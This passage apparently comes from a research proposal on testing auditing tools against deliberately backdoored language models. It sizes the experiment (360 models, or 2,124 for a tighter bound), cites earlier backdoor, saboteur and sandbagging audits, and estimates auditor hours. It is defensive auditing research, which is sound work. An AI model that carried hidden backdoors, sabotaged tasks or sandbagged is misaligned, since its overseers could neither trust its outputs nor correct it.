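This requires training 360 models. Ten behaviors, three training methods, three strengths and three seeds make 270 faulty models, and one clean control for each combination of behavior, method and seed adds 90. That is feasible with fine-tuning, since Hughes and colleagues trained roughly 800 backdoored models for ToxScreen. Repeating a large part of the original training for every model would take far more compute.

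Even then, the test would cover only ten behaviors. A tool that found all ten could still miss up to 26% of other behaviors from the same population. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 behaviors and, with the same design, 2,124 models, too many for human auditors to examine in depth. The overt-saboteur audit took two hours for five models, and at that pace 2,124 models would take about 850 hours. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models. Automated auditors would have to do most of the auditing, with people checking a random sample.
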